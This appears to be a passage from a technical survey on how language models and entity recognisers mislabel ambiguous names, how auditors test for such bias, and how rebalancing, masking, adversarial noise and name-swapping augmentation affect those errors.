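The auditor usually can't count how often a name had each label in training, so they can't sort test names into seen and unseen or find the minority cells. They can still count how often a name occurs in large text collections. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Liu, Xiong and Schütze, 2026) used a tool for this, Infini-gram, to pick invented names that were unlikely to be in the models' training data, keeping only those that never occurred in the collections. But a string count doesn't show whether "Jordan" meant a person or a country, and the collections may differ from the text a given model was trained on.

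The auditor therefore has to test the model by changing its inputs. One way is to ask the model for the type of a name on its own, which shows its default label, and then put the name in sentences where the context makes a different type correct. A name with no strong default, placed in the same sentences, serves as the control.

### An audit with 1.9 billion predictions

The largest audit of this kind concerns labels that describe an entity, such as "credible", instead of entity types. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) used sentences meant to have the same correct label whatever name they contain, in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*. In one sentence, a country announces an ambitious plan, but its funding claims collapse when partners ask for proof. The correct label is "not credible" whether the country is Sweden or Algeria.

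They chose four tasks for each kind of name. Sentiment was one of the four each time.

| Names | Number | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 984 | Leadership, policy intent, ethical misconduct |
| Countries and territories | 228 | Diplomatic credibility, humanitarian resilience, breaches of international law |
| Companies | 1,200 | Financial risk, regulatory violations, product or service quality |

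GPT-5.1 wrote about 1,000 sentences per task. The researchers put every relevant name into every sentence and gave the resulting sentences to 16 open models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Aya families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They ran the tests in English, Russian and Chinese, using four prompts that differed in whether they included examples and whether the labels were words or numbers.

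To measure bias, they gave each label a weight $w_k$, higher for more favourable labels. The score of name $e$ in sentence $j$ is the average weight under the model's probabilities. They then compared it with the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of the scores that all the names received in that sentence:

$$s(e,j)=\sum_k w_k\,p(k\mid e,j),\qquad \delta(e,j)=\frac{s(e,j)-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

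A name's bias score is the average of $\delta$ over sentences and tasks. It is positive if the name attracts more favourable labels than the average name does.

$\delta$ can be large even when the model chooses the right label. Suppose "credible" has weight 2 and "not credible" weight 1, and a model gives "credible" a probability of 0.10 for Sweden and 0.02 for North Korea. The scores are 1.10 and 1.02. If the mean score is 1.06 and the standard deviation is 0.02, $\delta$ is +2 for Sweden and −2 for North Korea, although the model correctly labels both "not credible". The measure also misses any error that affects all names equally, because it compares each name with the average.

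Among countries, the bias scores ranged from +0.62 for Sweden to −1.26 for North Korea. Among companies, Google scored highest (+0.82) and PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company, lowest (−0.59). Among politicians, Jacinda Ardern scored highest (+0.55) and Donald Trump lowest (−0.87). Western industrialised countries averaged 0.277 and the Global South −0.053. Politicians of the centre and left averaged 0.040, and those of the right and far right −0.052.

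For some names, the sign of the result changed with the task. Israel averaged +0.149 on three tasks but −0.427 on breaches of international law. An auditor therefore can't assume that a name's result on one labelling task holds for another.

The biases mostly kept the same direction after instruction tuning, which suggests that they came largely from pretraining. The average bias was smaller in tuned models (0.346 against 0.432), but Elbouanani and colleagues report a standardised effect of only 0.086, which is negligible by their own scale. They also print the same two averages for the variation between languages, so one of the pairs may be a mistake. Bias was slightly larger when the prompt contained examples (0.092 against 0.074). Those examples had "X" in place of the name, so they could not have taught the model to link a name with a label.

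### How often the label changes

The paper's F1 scores are closer to what an auditor needs. Most names had an F1 close to the average, and the best was only 0.009 above it. North Korea was 0.10 below average across its tasks and 0.16 below on credibility. Names with strongly positive scores, such as Ardern, also tended to do worse than average. We would expect this with a test set that has equal numbers of sentences for each label, since a name that biases the model towards "credible" causes errors on the sentences where the country is not credible.

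Replacing every name with "X" did not significantly change performance. Hiding names would therefore barely change overall F1 in these tasks, even if it helped with the few badly affected names.

Some of the shifts may not be errors. F1 averaged 0.868 on credibility, which has two labels, but 0.375 on regulatory violations, which has six levels from "no violation" to "fraud". The researchers filtered the sentences for length and complexity, not for whether people agreed on the label. If a sentence could describe either a "major" or a "severe" violation, a prediction that changes with the name isn't clearly spurious. Credibility is a better test, and it shows a clear drop for North Korea.

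To check the artificial sentences against real text, Elbouanani and colleagues took news sentences, social media posts, financial text and fact-checked claims from four datasets. They replaced the original name with a placeholder, used GPT-5.1 to remove clues such as gender and place, and tried many names in each sentence. They correlated each name's bias score on this text with its score on artificial sentences for the same task. The correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.94 for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B in English, and from 0.57 to 0.98 across seven models and three languages.

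Names therefore rank in much the same order in artificial sentences as in real ones. The check covers sentiment, political stance and truthfulness, but not the specialised tasks, such as identifying breaches of international law. High correlations also don't show that context determines the label, because a general preference for some names would affect both sets of sentences.

### Preferences among names

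A model can prefer some names to others without mislabelling anything. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) tested five small models on sentences with a blank for the name, such as one about someone going to a 20th high school reunion. The models had to choose which of two first names fitted better. Across 300,000 responses, they tended to favour names more typical of women, older people and white people. The order of the options mattered more than the gender, age or race associated with a name. The odds of choosing the name listed first were between 2.5 and 22 times those of choosing the name listed second.

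Most of these choices have no correct answer, so they reveal associations but not labelling errors. To link the associations to errors, a tester would have to show that the same names change the model's label for a sentence whose context determines the correct label.

Changing the names in a prompt can also make almost no difference to accuracy. Liu and colleagues asked nine models factual questions set in short stories, such as which official language a named traveller should use on forms in a given country. In English prompts, replacing English names with Arabic, Japanese, Korean or Chinese ones usually changed accuracy by about one percentage point or less. However, the traveller's name is irrelevant to the question, whereas in entity recognition the model must label the name itself.

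### Labelled examples and misleading names in 2022

In an early study, *Robustness of Demonstration-based Learning Under Limited Data Scenario*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested whether labelled examples in the input help with misleading names. They added one example of each entity type to every sentence that BERT read, in training and in testing. They fine-tuned BERT, which had only about 110 million parameters, on a handful of CoNLL-2003 sentences, so this was not prompting in today's sense.

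They used NRB, the benchmark of misleading names, and WTS, its control set in which the same names have their usual type. With five training examples per type, the F1 scores were:

| Test set | Without examples in the input | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | 28.71 | 46.25 |
| WTS (usual type) | 27.00 | 68.07 |
| NRB (misleading names) | 15.82 | 29.44 |

With 20 training examples per type, the examples in the input still raised the WTS score from 69.76 to 82.57, but they lowered the NRB score. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method relies on cues in the name instead of the context.

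The changed predictions support this. When the examples led BERT to label a previously unlabelled word as a person, the new label was right in 1,124 of 1,188 cases on WTS, but only 223 of 756 on NRB. For instance, BERT wrongly changed "Clinton" from no label to person in a sentence about a post office that "operated at Clinton".

But BERT probably did not learn these cues from the labels in the examples. On CoNLL-2003, examples with deliberately wrong labels gave an F1 of 46.23, almost the same as examples with correct labels, and strings of random words gave 41.33. The added text may have only made BERT more likely to label words as names, with BERT then choosing the type based on its existing associations with each name. The result is mainly of historical interest because much larger models can use the labels in a prompt in ways that BERT did not.

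### Skewed labels among the examples

In prompted models, the effect of having more examples of one label than another depends on how extreme the imbalance is. *Beyond Performance* (2024) tested 197 two-label tasks with eight examples in the prompt, varying how many examples had each label. For most tasks, imbalance made little difference unless the rarer label had one example or none.

*In-Context Fixation* (2026) tested six models with up to 8 billion parameters on the extreme case, in which all eight examples in the prompt have the same label. Accuracy on items from the other category was 0 to 12%, compared with 51 to 86% when the labels were shuffled. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 42% when seven of the eight labels were misleading and 0% when all eight were.

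Extreme imbalance is hard to avoid in prompts for entity recognition. OntoNotes has 18 entity types, so a prompt with eight labelled names leaves at least ten types without an example. Results from two-label tasks may not apply to such prompts, but they are a reason to test the types missing from the prompt separately.

Larger models appear less sensitive to uneven label distributions. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) found that the majority label had a weaker effect on sentiment predictions in larger and instruction-tuned models. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) made the same letter the correct answer in every example of a multiple-choice test. This changed the scores of small models most, but it also affected larger ones.

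In a more recent experiment, Mo, Zhang and colleagues (*Decoupled Predictive Decision Making*, 2026) asked Qwen3.5-27B whether steps in a chain of reasoning were correct. In their object-tracking task, 77% of the 689 examples were correct steps. For comparison, they used Qwen only to turn the same examples into vectors, then gave the vectors to LimiX-2, a model trained on structured data.

| Method | Correct steps accepted | Faulty steps rejected | Accuracy | Mean recall |
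|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen with examples in the prompt | 350 of 358 | 42 of 104 | 84.8 | 69.1 |
| LimiX-2 with vectors from Qwen | 343 of 358 | 93 of 104 | 94.4 | 92.6 |

Qwen labeled most of the faulty steps as correct, yet its accuracy looks respectable because faulty steps are rare. LimiX-2's result shows that the examples contained enough information to identify most of the faulty steps. Mo and colleagues attribute Qwen's errors to majority bias, but they did not repeat the test with balanced examples, so Qwen may instead be poor at spotting faulty steps.

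One simple check for a skew is total variation distance, which *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) uses to compare the predicted share of each label, $\hat p_k$, with the true share, $p_k$:

$$\text{TVD}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_k|\hat p_k-p_k|$$

Qwen labelled 412 of the 462 steps as correct (89.2%), but 77.5% were actually correct, a distance of 11.7 points. The distance for LimiX-2 was 0.9 points. A low distance doesn't guarantee accurate labels, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

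The tester should also skew the examples towards each label in turn. *In-Context Fixation* found the same collapse in both directions, but *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports a directional effect in a language model that grades answers. The latter study kept the order of the examples fixed so that an effect of order could not be mistaken for an effect of the labels.

These experiments vary how often a label appears, not which name it appears with. Models can also learn other surface cues from a prompt. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) studied one of these, the link between a text's length and its label. A direct test for names would use equal numbers of persons and places as examples, but make "Jordan" a person every time. The tester would then ask the model to label "Jordan" in a sentence where it is clearly the country, and repeat the test with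 a different name in the examples.

### Current models on ambiguous names

The closest recent test of entity labelling is by Pham and colleagues, who used rare personal names that resemble other words. They also tried to improve the results by changing the prompt. One version told the model to consider that unusual phrases might be names, and another added an example in which "Italys" was a person. The table gives the percentage of ambiguous names that each model found.

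| Model | Original prompt | With the instruction | With the instruction and example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 86 | 88 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78 | 82 | 95 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 84 | 84 | 87 |

A single example can therefore change how a model labels many other names. But every ambiguous name in the test belonged to a person, so a model's score would also improve if it had only become more likely to label any name "person". Testing it on sentences in which similar words refer to places or minerals would show whether it had become better at using context.

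Prompted models can also miss names because of instructions in the text they process, rather than learned associations. Pham and colleagues tested Clio, a tool that Anthropic uses to summarise conversations without revealing personal details. When a user's message asked the model to keep a name intact, the share of summaries that revealed an ambiguous name rose from 3.9% to 18.2%. The share for common names stayed at 7.6%. An auditor should therefore test names in text without such requests before attributing a miss to the name.

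The newest models in that study are Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash. No one appears to have published a test of the leading models of late 2026 on sentences like those in NRB, which clearly give well-known names a type other than their usual one. The audit by Elbouanani and colleagues isn't such a test, because its models date from December 2023 to April 2025 and none of its tasks involves identifying an entity's type.

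## Rebalancing the classes, and what it leaves uncorrected

Class balancing gives rare labels more influence, either during training or when the classifier chooses a label. It is the usual remedy for long-tailed data and can correct errors caused by a class being rare. But it applies the same correction to every name in a class, so it can weaken the link between "Chinese" and nationality while strengthening the link between "Gardens" and location.

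### Resampling and weighted losses

Resampling changes how often training uses examples of each class. Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, give a general formula for the probability of drawing an example from class $j$, which has $n_j$ examples:

$$p_j=\frac{n_j^q}{\sum_i n_i^q}$$

With $q=1$, each class is sampled in proportion to its share of the data. With $q=0$, every class is equally likely, and $q=1/2$ is a compromise called square-root sampling. Training can also start with the original proportions and move gradually towards equal ones.

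Resampling works less well for entity recognisers, which usually train on whole sentences. Copying a sentence that mentions a language also copies all its other words, most of which are not part of any name. Nemoto and colleagues therefore consider resampling unsuitable for the task.

A weighted loss acts on individual words. It multiplies the loss by a weight $\omega_y$ that depends on the correct label $y$:

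$$L=-\omega_y\log p_y$$

The weight is often the inverse of the class count. With the class totals of the larger OntoNotes training set, each language mention would count 26 times as much as each nationality mention.

Nemoto and colleagues' own method does the opposite and gives extra weight to words that belong to no name, by far the largest class:

$$L=\lambda L_{\text{all words}}+(1-\lambda)L_{\text{words outside names}}$$

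For BERT on OntoNotes, the method sets $\lambda$ to 0.125, so a word inside a name has roughly an eighth of the weight of a word outside one. With BERT, it had the best macro F1 on all four datasets tested, ahead of focal loss. Rare classes can therefore benefit from a better boundary between names and other words, even when their examples count for less. But the method gives every entity type the same weight, so it does not change the balance between nationalities and languages.

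### Logit adjustment

Logit adjustment corrects the classifier's scores by the label frequencies. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-tail learning via logit adjustment*, apply the correction either after training or inside the loss. Write $\pi_y$ for the share of training examples with label $y$. After training, the adjusted classifier chooses

$$\arg\max_y\,(z_y-\tau\log\pi_y)$$

where $\tau$ sets the strength of the correction. In the other version, training adds $\tau\log\pi_y$ to each logit inside the loss, and the classifier later uses its logits without adjustment. *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) applies the technique to photographs of snakes, with 6,472 images of the most common species and 5 of the rarest.

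By Bayes' rule, subtracting $\log\pi_y$ removes $P(y)$ but preserves $P(x\mid y)$, as *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) explains. In entity recognition, $x$ is the name and its context, so $P(x\mid y)$ still contains the link between the name and the label.

*Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021), a survey, says that logit adjustment in theory minimises the average error per class. This is the same as maximising mean recall, which ignores false positives. Rare labels remain rare in most real text, so an adjusted classifier may use them too often. If we know each label's share of the new text, we can correct for this by adding the logarithm of that share to the label's adjusted score, but the survey notes that these shares are usually unknown.

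Class counts can also be an inaccurate measure of a particular model's bias. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) points out that the correction assumes the model has learned $P(y\mid x)$ accurately. It proposes estimating the class shares from the model's predicted probabilities instead.

### The new odds for "Chinese" and "Gardens"

Balancing by class multiplies the count of each label by a rate that is the same for every name. For a name $e$ and two labels $a$ and $b$, the odds become

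$$\text{new odds}=\frac{n(e,a)}{n(e,b)}\times\left(\frac{n_b}{n_a}\right)^{1-q}$$

When the classes are equal ($q=0$), the class term in the log-odds is zero and the name term is unchanged. The table uses the class totals from *Dependency-Aware Named Entity Recognition with Relative and Global Attentions* and the name counts from Nan and colleagues.

| Sampling | "Chinese", nationality : language | "Gardens", location : organisation |
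|---|---|---|
| Original proportions | 28 : 1 | 6.5 : 1 |
| Square-root | 5.5 : 1 | 22 : 1 |
| Equal classes | 1.1 : 1 | 73 : 1 |

Making languages as common as nationalities in training means using each language mention about 26.3 times. The 20 mentions of "Chinese" as a language then count as 526, almost as many as the 568 mentions of it as a nationality. Making locations as common as organisations means using each location about 11.2 times, so the 13 "Gardens" locations count as 145, while the two "Gardens" organisations still count as two.

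Suppose the context is ten times as likely to appear with the rarer meaning of the name as with the more common one. For "Chinese", equalising the classes raises the probability of language from 0.26 to 0.90, which corrects the error. For "Gardens", it lowers the probability of organisation from 0.61 to 0.12, which makes a correct prediction wrong.

The exact figures depend on the version of OntoNotes, but the direction of the change is more certain. *Information Extraction in Domain and Generic Documents* (2023) describes a relatively balanced portion of the training data in which organisations still outnumber locations by 5.9 to 1 and nationalities outnumber languages by 7.4 to 1.

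Balancing does very little when the classes are already nearly equal. In CoNLL-2003, it would change the odds between location and organisation by a factor of only 1.13, so the link between "Philadelphia" and the organisation label would remain almost as strong.

### Focal loss

Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the classifier already labels with confidence, whatever their class:

$$L=-(1-p_y)^\gamma\log p_y$$

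With $\gamma=2$, focal loss is 1% of the ordinary cross-entropy loss when the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and 81% when that probability is 0.1. Focal loss therefore reduces the influence of the many examples whose labels the model can already predict from the name.

For a classifier that sees only the name and chooses between two labels, we can calculate that the probability of nationality for "Chinese" settles at 0.97 with cross-entropy and at about 0.78 with focal loss and $\gamma=2$. The probability of location for "Gardens" falls from 0.87 to about 0.67. Unlike class balancing, focal loss moves the probabilities for both names towards 0.5, but the more frequent label is still the more likely one. Focal loss would correct the rarer uses only if giving exceptions a larger share of the gradient made the classifier rely more on context.

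### Two-stage methods

Kang and colleagues separate learning the features from choosing the label. They first train the whole network on the data in its original proportions, then fix the encoder and adjust only the last layer, which turns each vector into scores. They describe three ways to do this:

- **Classifier retraining** gives the last layer new random weights and trains it for a few more passes, sampling every class equally.
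- **Tau-normalisation** needs no further training. It divides the weight vector of each class by a power of its length, $\tilde w_j=w_j/\lVert w_j\rVert^\tau$, with $\tau$ between 0 and 1.
- **Learnable weight scaling** multiplies each weight vector by a single number, $\tilde w_j=f_jw_j$, and learns these numbers by sampling every class equally.

Tau-normalisation relies on a pattern that Kang and colleagues found in image classifiers. After ordinary training, classes with more examples tended to have longer weight vectors. Tau-normalisation shortens the long vectors more than the short ones, which reduces the advantage of the larger classes.

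On three large image collections, these methods outperformed more elaborate ones, and the features learned from unbalanced data worked best. Kang and colleagues conclude that imbalance may not prevent a network from learning good features. However, they tested on sets with equal numbers of images per class, where overusing a rare label causes fewer errors than it does in ordinary text.

Tau-normalisation and learnable weight scaling change the length of a weight vector but not its direction, so they scale the evidence from the name and from the context by the same factor. Classifier retraining can change the direction, but it uses the rebalanced counts, in which "Gardens" is labelled a location 73 times as often as an organisation.

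### Results on text

Nan and colleagues compared focal loss and the two-stage methods on entity recognition (OntoNotes and ATIS) and event detection (ACE 2005 and MAVEN). The table gives macro F1 on the classes with few training examples. The baseline is a BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads the sentence in both directions. Several of the two-stage methods' scores are almost identical to the BiLSTM's, which suggests that these methods build on it.

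| Method | OntoNotes | ATIS | ACE 2005 | MAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 69.9 | 69.0 | 35.6 | 40.7 |
| Focal loss | 65.5 | 49.8 | 42.9 | 51.5 |
| Classifier retraining | 68.5 | 71.7 | 47.4 | 55.4 |
| Tau-normalisation | 66.7 | 68.0 | 35.6 | 26.7 |
| Learnable weight scaling | 64.9 | 69.1 | 35.6 | 38.7 |

Classifier retraining worked best overall, with gains of 11.8 points on ACE 2005 and 14.7 on MAVEN. Most of the benefit went to rare classes, and scores on frequent classes rose by only 1.5 and 2.7 points. But on OntoNotes, no method matched the baseline on rare classes. With classifier retraining, mean recall on these classes also fell, from 67.5 to 64.1. False positives can't explain a drop in recall, so the new last layer may have overfitted the few examples it had.

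The results for tau-normalisation are harder to explain. On ACE 2005, it raised mean recall on frequent classes from 64.9 to 82.7 but did not raise it on rare ones. On MAVEN, it lowered recall and F1 for rare, medium and frequent classes. The pattern in weight lengths may not hold for these models, which must also separate events from a very large "no event" class. By contrast, *Improving Long-Tailed Object Detection with Balanced Group Softmax and Metric Learning* (2025) chose tau-normalisation for finding objects in photographs because it performed best of the four options considered.

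The relation extraction results show that rebalancing can increase false positives. On the rare relations in NYT24, a news dataset, an ordinary model had a mean recall of 24.0 and a macro F1 of 26.7. Classifier retraining raised mean recall to 66.0 but lowered macro F1 to 24.2, so it must have assigned the rare labels wrongly much more often. Every recall score for these relations is an even whole number, which suggests that the test set contains very few examples of them.

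A better encoder often helped more than rebalancing. Without any correction for uneven classes, BERT beat every method in the table on the rare classes of OntoNotes (76.5), ACE 2005 and MAVEN. It did worse than classifier retraining only on ATIS, where it scored 65.9.

The mixed results are compatible with the calculations for "Chinese" and "Gardens" but don't test them, because each score averages over all the names in a class. A direct test would compare errors on individual names before and after balancing. If the calculations are right, balancing should reduce errors on "Chinese" as a language and increase errors on "Gardens" as an organisation.

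### Balancing names and labels together

To correct both names, the weights have to depend on the name as well as the label. Group reweighting treats each pair of name and label as a group and gives every mention in it the weight

$$w(e,y)=\frac{1}{n(e,y)}$$

Each label of a name then has the same total weight. The class and name terms cancel, and only the context favours one label over another. For "Gardens", each organisation mention counts 6.5 times as much as each location mention.

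Another option is to weight the mentions so that names and labels become statistically independent. Dharmasiri and colleagues measure the strength of a spurious link between a name $e$ and a label $y$ by the ratio $P(e,y)/(P(e)P(y))$, whose logarithm is pointwise mutual information (PMI). The ratio is 1 when the two are independent, and about 47 for "Gardens" and location in the smaller OntoNotes training set. Weighting each mention by $P(e)P(y)/P(e,y)$ would bring the ratio to 1 for every pair if every name occurred with every label. When a name occurs with only one label, no weighting can remove the link. "Gardens" occurs as both a location and an organisation, so the weights would remove the name term between these two labels but keep the class term. With the larger set's totals, the odds for "Gardens" would then favour organisation over location by about 11 to 1.

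Both schemes also remove useful information. In "James won the league", only the name shows that the winner is a person. If training gave "James" equal weight as a person and as a team, the recogniser would have little basis for choosing between the two labels.

Most names lack the examples that group reweighting needs. About 98% of the distinct names in the smaller OntoNotes training set have only one label, and no weight can fill an empty cell. Where the cell isn't empty, it may still be tiny. Balancing by discarding examples would leave 4 of the 15 "Gardens" mentions and 40 of the 588 for "Chinese". Weighting keeps them all, but a few mentions then dominate. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted examples that would be about as informative:

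$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The result is about 7 for "Gardens" and 77 for "Chinese". An auditor can get larger groups by pooling names within each label into two groups, one for mentions that have the name's usual label and one for mentions that don't.

Worst-group training adjusts the weights as it goes. It minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest average loss, $L_g$:

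$$\min_\theta\max_g L_g(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. A large network can make both group reweighting and worst-group training ineffective by memorising the small groups. Once it has memorised the two sentences in which "Gardens" is an organisation, their loss is close to zero, so giving them a higher weight has almost no effect. This is a plausible reason why large networks still did badly on the worst group in Sagawa and colleagues' photograph experiments, despite the extra weight on rare groups.

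Balanced groups are not always the best training data. Chou and Hoang found that some small transformers learned the correct rule more often when exceptions were rare. Dharmasiri and colleagues found that weakening the measured link in the data does not reliably help either. Some of their methods for choosing a smaller training set weakened it by favouring difficult examples, but the resulting classifiers were not consistently better on the worst-performing group.

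They also note that researchers often lack labels for the misleading feature, or find them ambiguous or expensive to collect. This is less of a problem for names, which are visible in the text. The difficulty with names is the number of groups. OntoNotes has tens of thousands, while a photograph dataset may have four.

### Annotated counterfactuals

Reweighting increases the penalty for an error but does not show the model which evidence to use. Hackstein and Bender tried to supply that information for image classifiers. Their method alters an image until the classifier changes its prediction, then has a teacher label the altered image. If the teacher's label stays the same, the classifier must have reacted to something irrelevant. The method then trains the classifier further on the original images and the newly labelled ones.

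They tested it on images of tissue and on photographs of faces, classified either by whether the person was smiling or by whether the person was male. The table gives F1 scores when the majority class was 30 times as large as the minority class.

| Minority images | Task | Ordinary training | Balanced batches | Focal loss | Annotated counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Smiling | 74.9 | 81.3 | 80.1 | 88.4 |
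| 100 | Male | 78.3 | 82.2 | 84.9 | 87.0 |
| 100 | Tissue | 85.3 | 86.8 | 89.4 | 91.5 |
| 200 | Smiling | 82.6 | 87.3 | 82.6 | 88.7 |
| 200 | Male | 84.4 | 89.1 | 87.3 | 90.2 |
| 200 | Tissue | 90.2 | 91.5 | 90.9 | 91.5 |

Annotated counterfactuals beat focal loss in every row and in most of the other settings. Their advantage over balanced batches was 4.7 to 7.1 points with 100 minority images, but at most 1.4 points with 200. The method therefore seems most useful when the minority class is very small.

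The comparison favours the counterfactuals in one respect, because they added information that the focal-loss classifier was trained without. The teacher, another classifier that Hackstein and Bender had trained on better data, labelled altered versions of 1,000 images. The F1 scores also cover the whole test set, so they don't show how much of the gain came from removing shortcuts. A fairer test would give the focal-loss classifier 1,000 additional images labelled by the same teacher.

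## Training with names hidden, replaced or disturbed

Other corrections change the training inputs instead of the weight of each example. They hide a name, replace it or add noise to its vector, so that the model has to use the context to label some mentions.

### Masking and freezing

Ghaddar and colleagues tested two corrections of this kind, masking and adversarial noise, together with a related method called freezing.

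Masking applies to names with at least three non-name words directly before or directly after them, which is about 35% of the names in CoNLL-2003 and 39% of those in OntoNotes. For each one, it adds a copy of the sentence to the training data, with BERT's [MASK] token in place of the name and the label unchanged. The original sentences stay in, so the model can still learn from names.

The rule counts the words around a name but doesn't check whether they determine its type. "James won the league" qualifies because three ordinary words follow the name. The masked copy then teaches the model that whatever "won the league" is a person, although it could be a team.

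Freezing keeps the lower half of BERT's layers at their pretrained values while training adjusts the rest. The aim is to preserve what BERT learned in pretraining about using context.

### Adversarial noise

Adversarial noise makes a name look like another type but keeps its correct label. It applies only to names that pass the three-word test, and it works as follows:

1. With probability $\lambda$, the method picks a wrong type for the name at random, such as "person" for "New York".
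2. It adds a learned vector for that pair of types, here "location to person", to the name's input vector. With four types, there are 12 such vectors.
3. The model predicts the correct label with its usual output layer and the wrong type with an extra one.
4. Training adjusts the model to predict the correct label. It separately adjusts the noise vectors and the extra layer to predict the wrong type.

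Write $\theta$ for the model's own parameters, $V$ for the noise vectors and $W$ for the weights of the extra layer. The two losses are

$$L_{\text{true}}(\theta)=-\sum_i \log p(y_i),\qquad L_{\text{noisy}}(V,W)=-\sum_{i:\,y'_i\neq y_i}\log p'(y'_i)$$

where $y_i$ is the correct label of word $i$, $y'_i$ is its label after step 1, and $p$ and $p'$ are the probabilities from the usual and extra layers. As the noise vectors get better at imitating the wrong type, the name becomes a less reliable guide, and the model can reduce its own loss by using the context.

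The method's one parameter, $\lambda$, sets how often this happens. Ghaddar and colleagues tried values from 0.3 to 0.9 and chose 0.8, which adds noise to about 28% of the names in CoNLL-2003 on each pass through the data. The method draws new wrong types on every pass.

### Results on misleading names

The table gives F1 scores for BERT-large. NRB contains the misleading names, and WTS contains the same names with their usual type.

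| Training method | CoNLL-2003 test | NRB | WTS | NRB, trained on OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.8 | 75.6 | 98.6 | 75.4 |
| Masking | 92.9 | 82.9 | 98.4 | 77.3 |
| Freezing | 92.7 | 83.1 | 98.4 | 79.8 |
| Adversarial noise | 92.7 | 86.1 | 98.3 | 85.8 |
| All three | 92.8 | 89.7 | 97.9 | 88.8 |

Together, the three methods removed more than half of the errors on NRB. Noise was the most effective single method, and masking helped much less with OntoNotes than with CoNLL-2003.

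NRB suits these methods because its sentences have clear evidence within two to four words of the name, and masking and noise train the model on names with at least three ordinary words beside them. The gains could be smaller where the evidence is further away. But the methods also raised F1 from 25.5 to 38.6 on the CoNLL-2003 test set with names shuffled across types.

The contexts in WTS barely favour one type over another, so its scores show how much this training hurts when the name is the main evidence. The drop from 98.6 to 97.9 is roughly 36 of its 5,192 sentences. An LSTM recogniser trained with masking and noise lost more on WTS, falling from 98.2 to 96.8, while its NRB score rose from 31.7 to 45.7.

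The gains were smaller in the seven other languages that Ghaddar and colleagues tested. With all three methods, the NRB scores of fine-tuned BERT models rose by between 2.8 points (Finnish) and 9.9 points (Afrikaans). The researchers kept their English settings, which may have limited the gains. Scores on the ordinary tests fell by 0.6 to 1.5 points. The researchers describe these losses as statistically insignificant overall, but the methods probably do lower ordinary scores slightly, because the scores fell in all seven languages.

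### Choosing between models

For English, the ordinary test barely helps in choosing between these methods. Ghaddar and colleagues trained eight versions of BERT-large on CoNLL-2003, some of which combined two of the methods. All eight scored between 92.7 and 92.9 on the ordinary test. Masking alone scored highest there, but on NRB it scored almost seven points below the best version. That best version and the original model gave different answers in fewer than 20 cases on any ordinary test set.

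A developer concerned about misleading names therefore needs a second validation set that contains them, and a control set like WTS to detect any loss on usual names. The control set is not enough by itself, because adding labelled examples to BERT's input, as Zhang and colleagues did, could raise the WTS score without raising the NRB score. If the developer uses NRB to choose a model, the final score should come from other sentences, because the choice will favour a model that happens to do well on the particular sentences in NRB.

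### Swapping names of the same type

Replacing names with others of the same type is a common way to enlarge a small training set. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Generator*, describe a version that collects all the names of each type from the training data and replaces a random name in a sentence with another of the same type. It keeps the new sentence only if a recogniser trained on the original data labels the new name correctly.

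They tested it on three Chinese datasets, using 100 to 500 training examples and two recognisers, an LSTM and BERT. An answer counted as correct if it overlapped the true name and had the right type.

| Dataset | Content | Entity types | Average gain in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNER | Clinical records | 1 | 8.7 |
| IDiag | Scanned health records | 1 | 5.2 |
| CLUENER | General text | 10 | 4.4 |

One of the first two averages is uncertain because the BERT scores for 400 and 500 examples are identical in both datasets, probably through a copying error. These two datasets each have only one entity type, so results on them can't show whether the method reduces confusion between types.

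The method seems to have increased the models' reliance on names. Zeng and colleagues blanked out either the names or the context in the test sentences and measured the fall in F1. For BERT trained on the CNER data without swaps, blanking the names lowered F1 by 71 points and blanking the context lowered it by 21. In most settings, the difference between the two drops grew after they added the swapped sentences. They conclude that most of the misleading correlations are in the context.

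The odds formula from earlier helps to explain this. Randomly swapping names within a type makes the name and the context independent among examples of the same label, as the formula assumes. Each name then appears in more contexts, and each context with more names, so a model can no longer learn that a label depends on one particular pairing. But the formula's class and name terms remain. If the method draws names as often as they occur in the data, the expected odds for "Gardens" stay at 6.5 to 1 in favour of location.

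Drawing evenly from a list of distinct names could change those odds, but only because "Gardens" is on the lists of both locations and organisations. Most names in OntoNotes have only one label, and swapping names within a type cannot give them another. The filter makes this worse because it discards the kind of sentence the training data lacks, such as one where a swap puts "Gardens" in the place of an organisation and the recogniser labels it a location.

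Recent methods that use language models have the same gap. *LLM-DA* (2024) prompts a model to replace names with others of the same type, or to write new sentences in which each name keeps its type. *PANER* (2025) has Llama 3.3 rewrite the context but keep the names unchanged. These methods can still be useful when data is scarce. *An Experimental Study on Data Augmentation Techniques for Named Entity Recognition* (2024) found that augmentation helped small training sets more than large ones, and that replacing context words worked better than replacing names.

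### Supplying the missing cases

To show a model that a name can have its rarer label, someone has to find or write sentences where the name has that label. One way to find them is through Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, as Ghaddar and colleagues did for NRB. The training sentences must not overlap with the test sentences.

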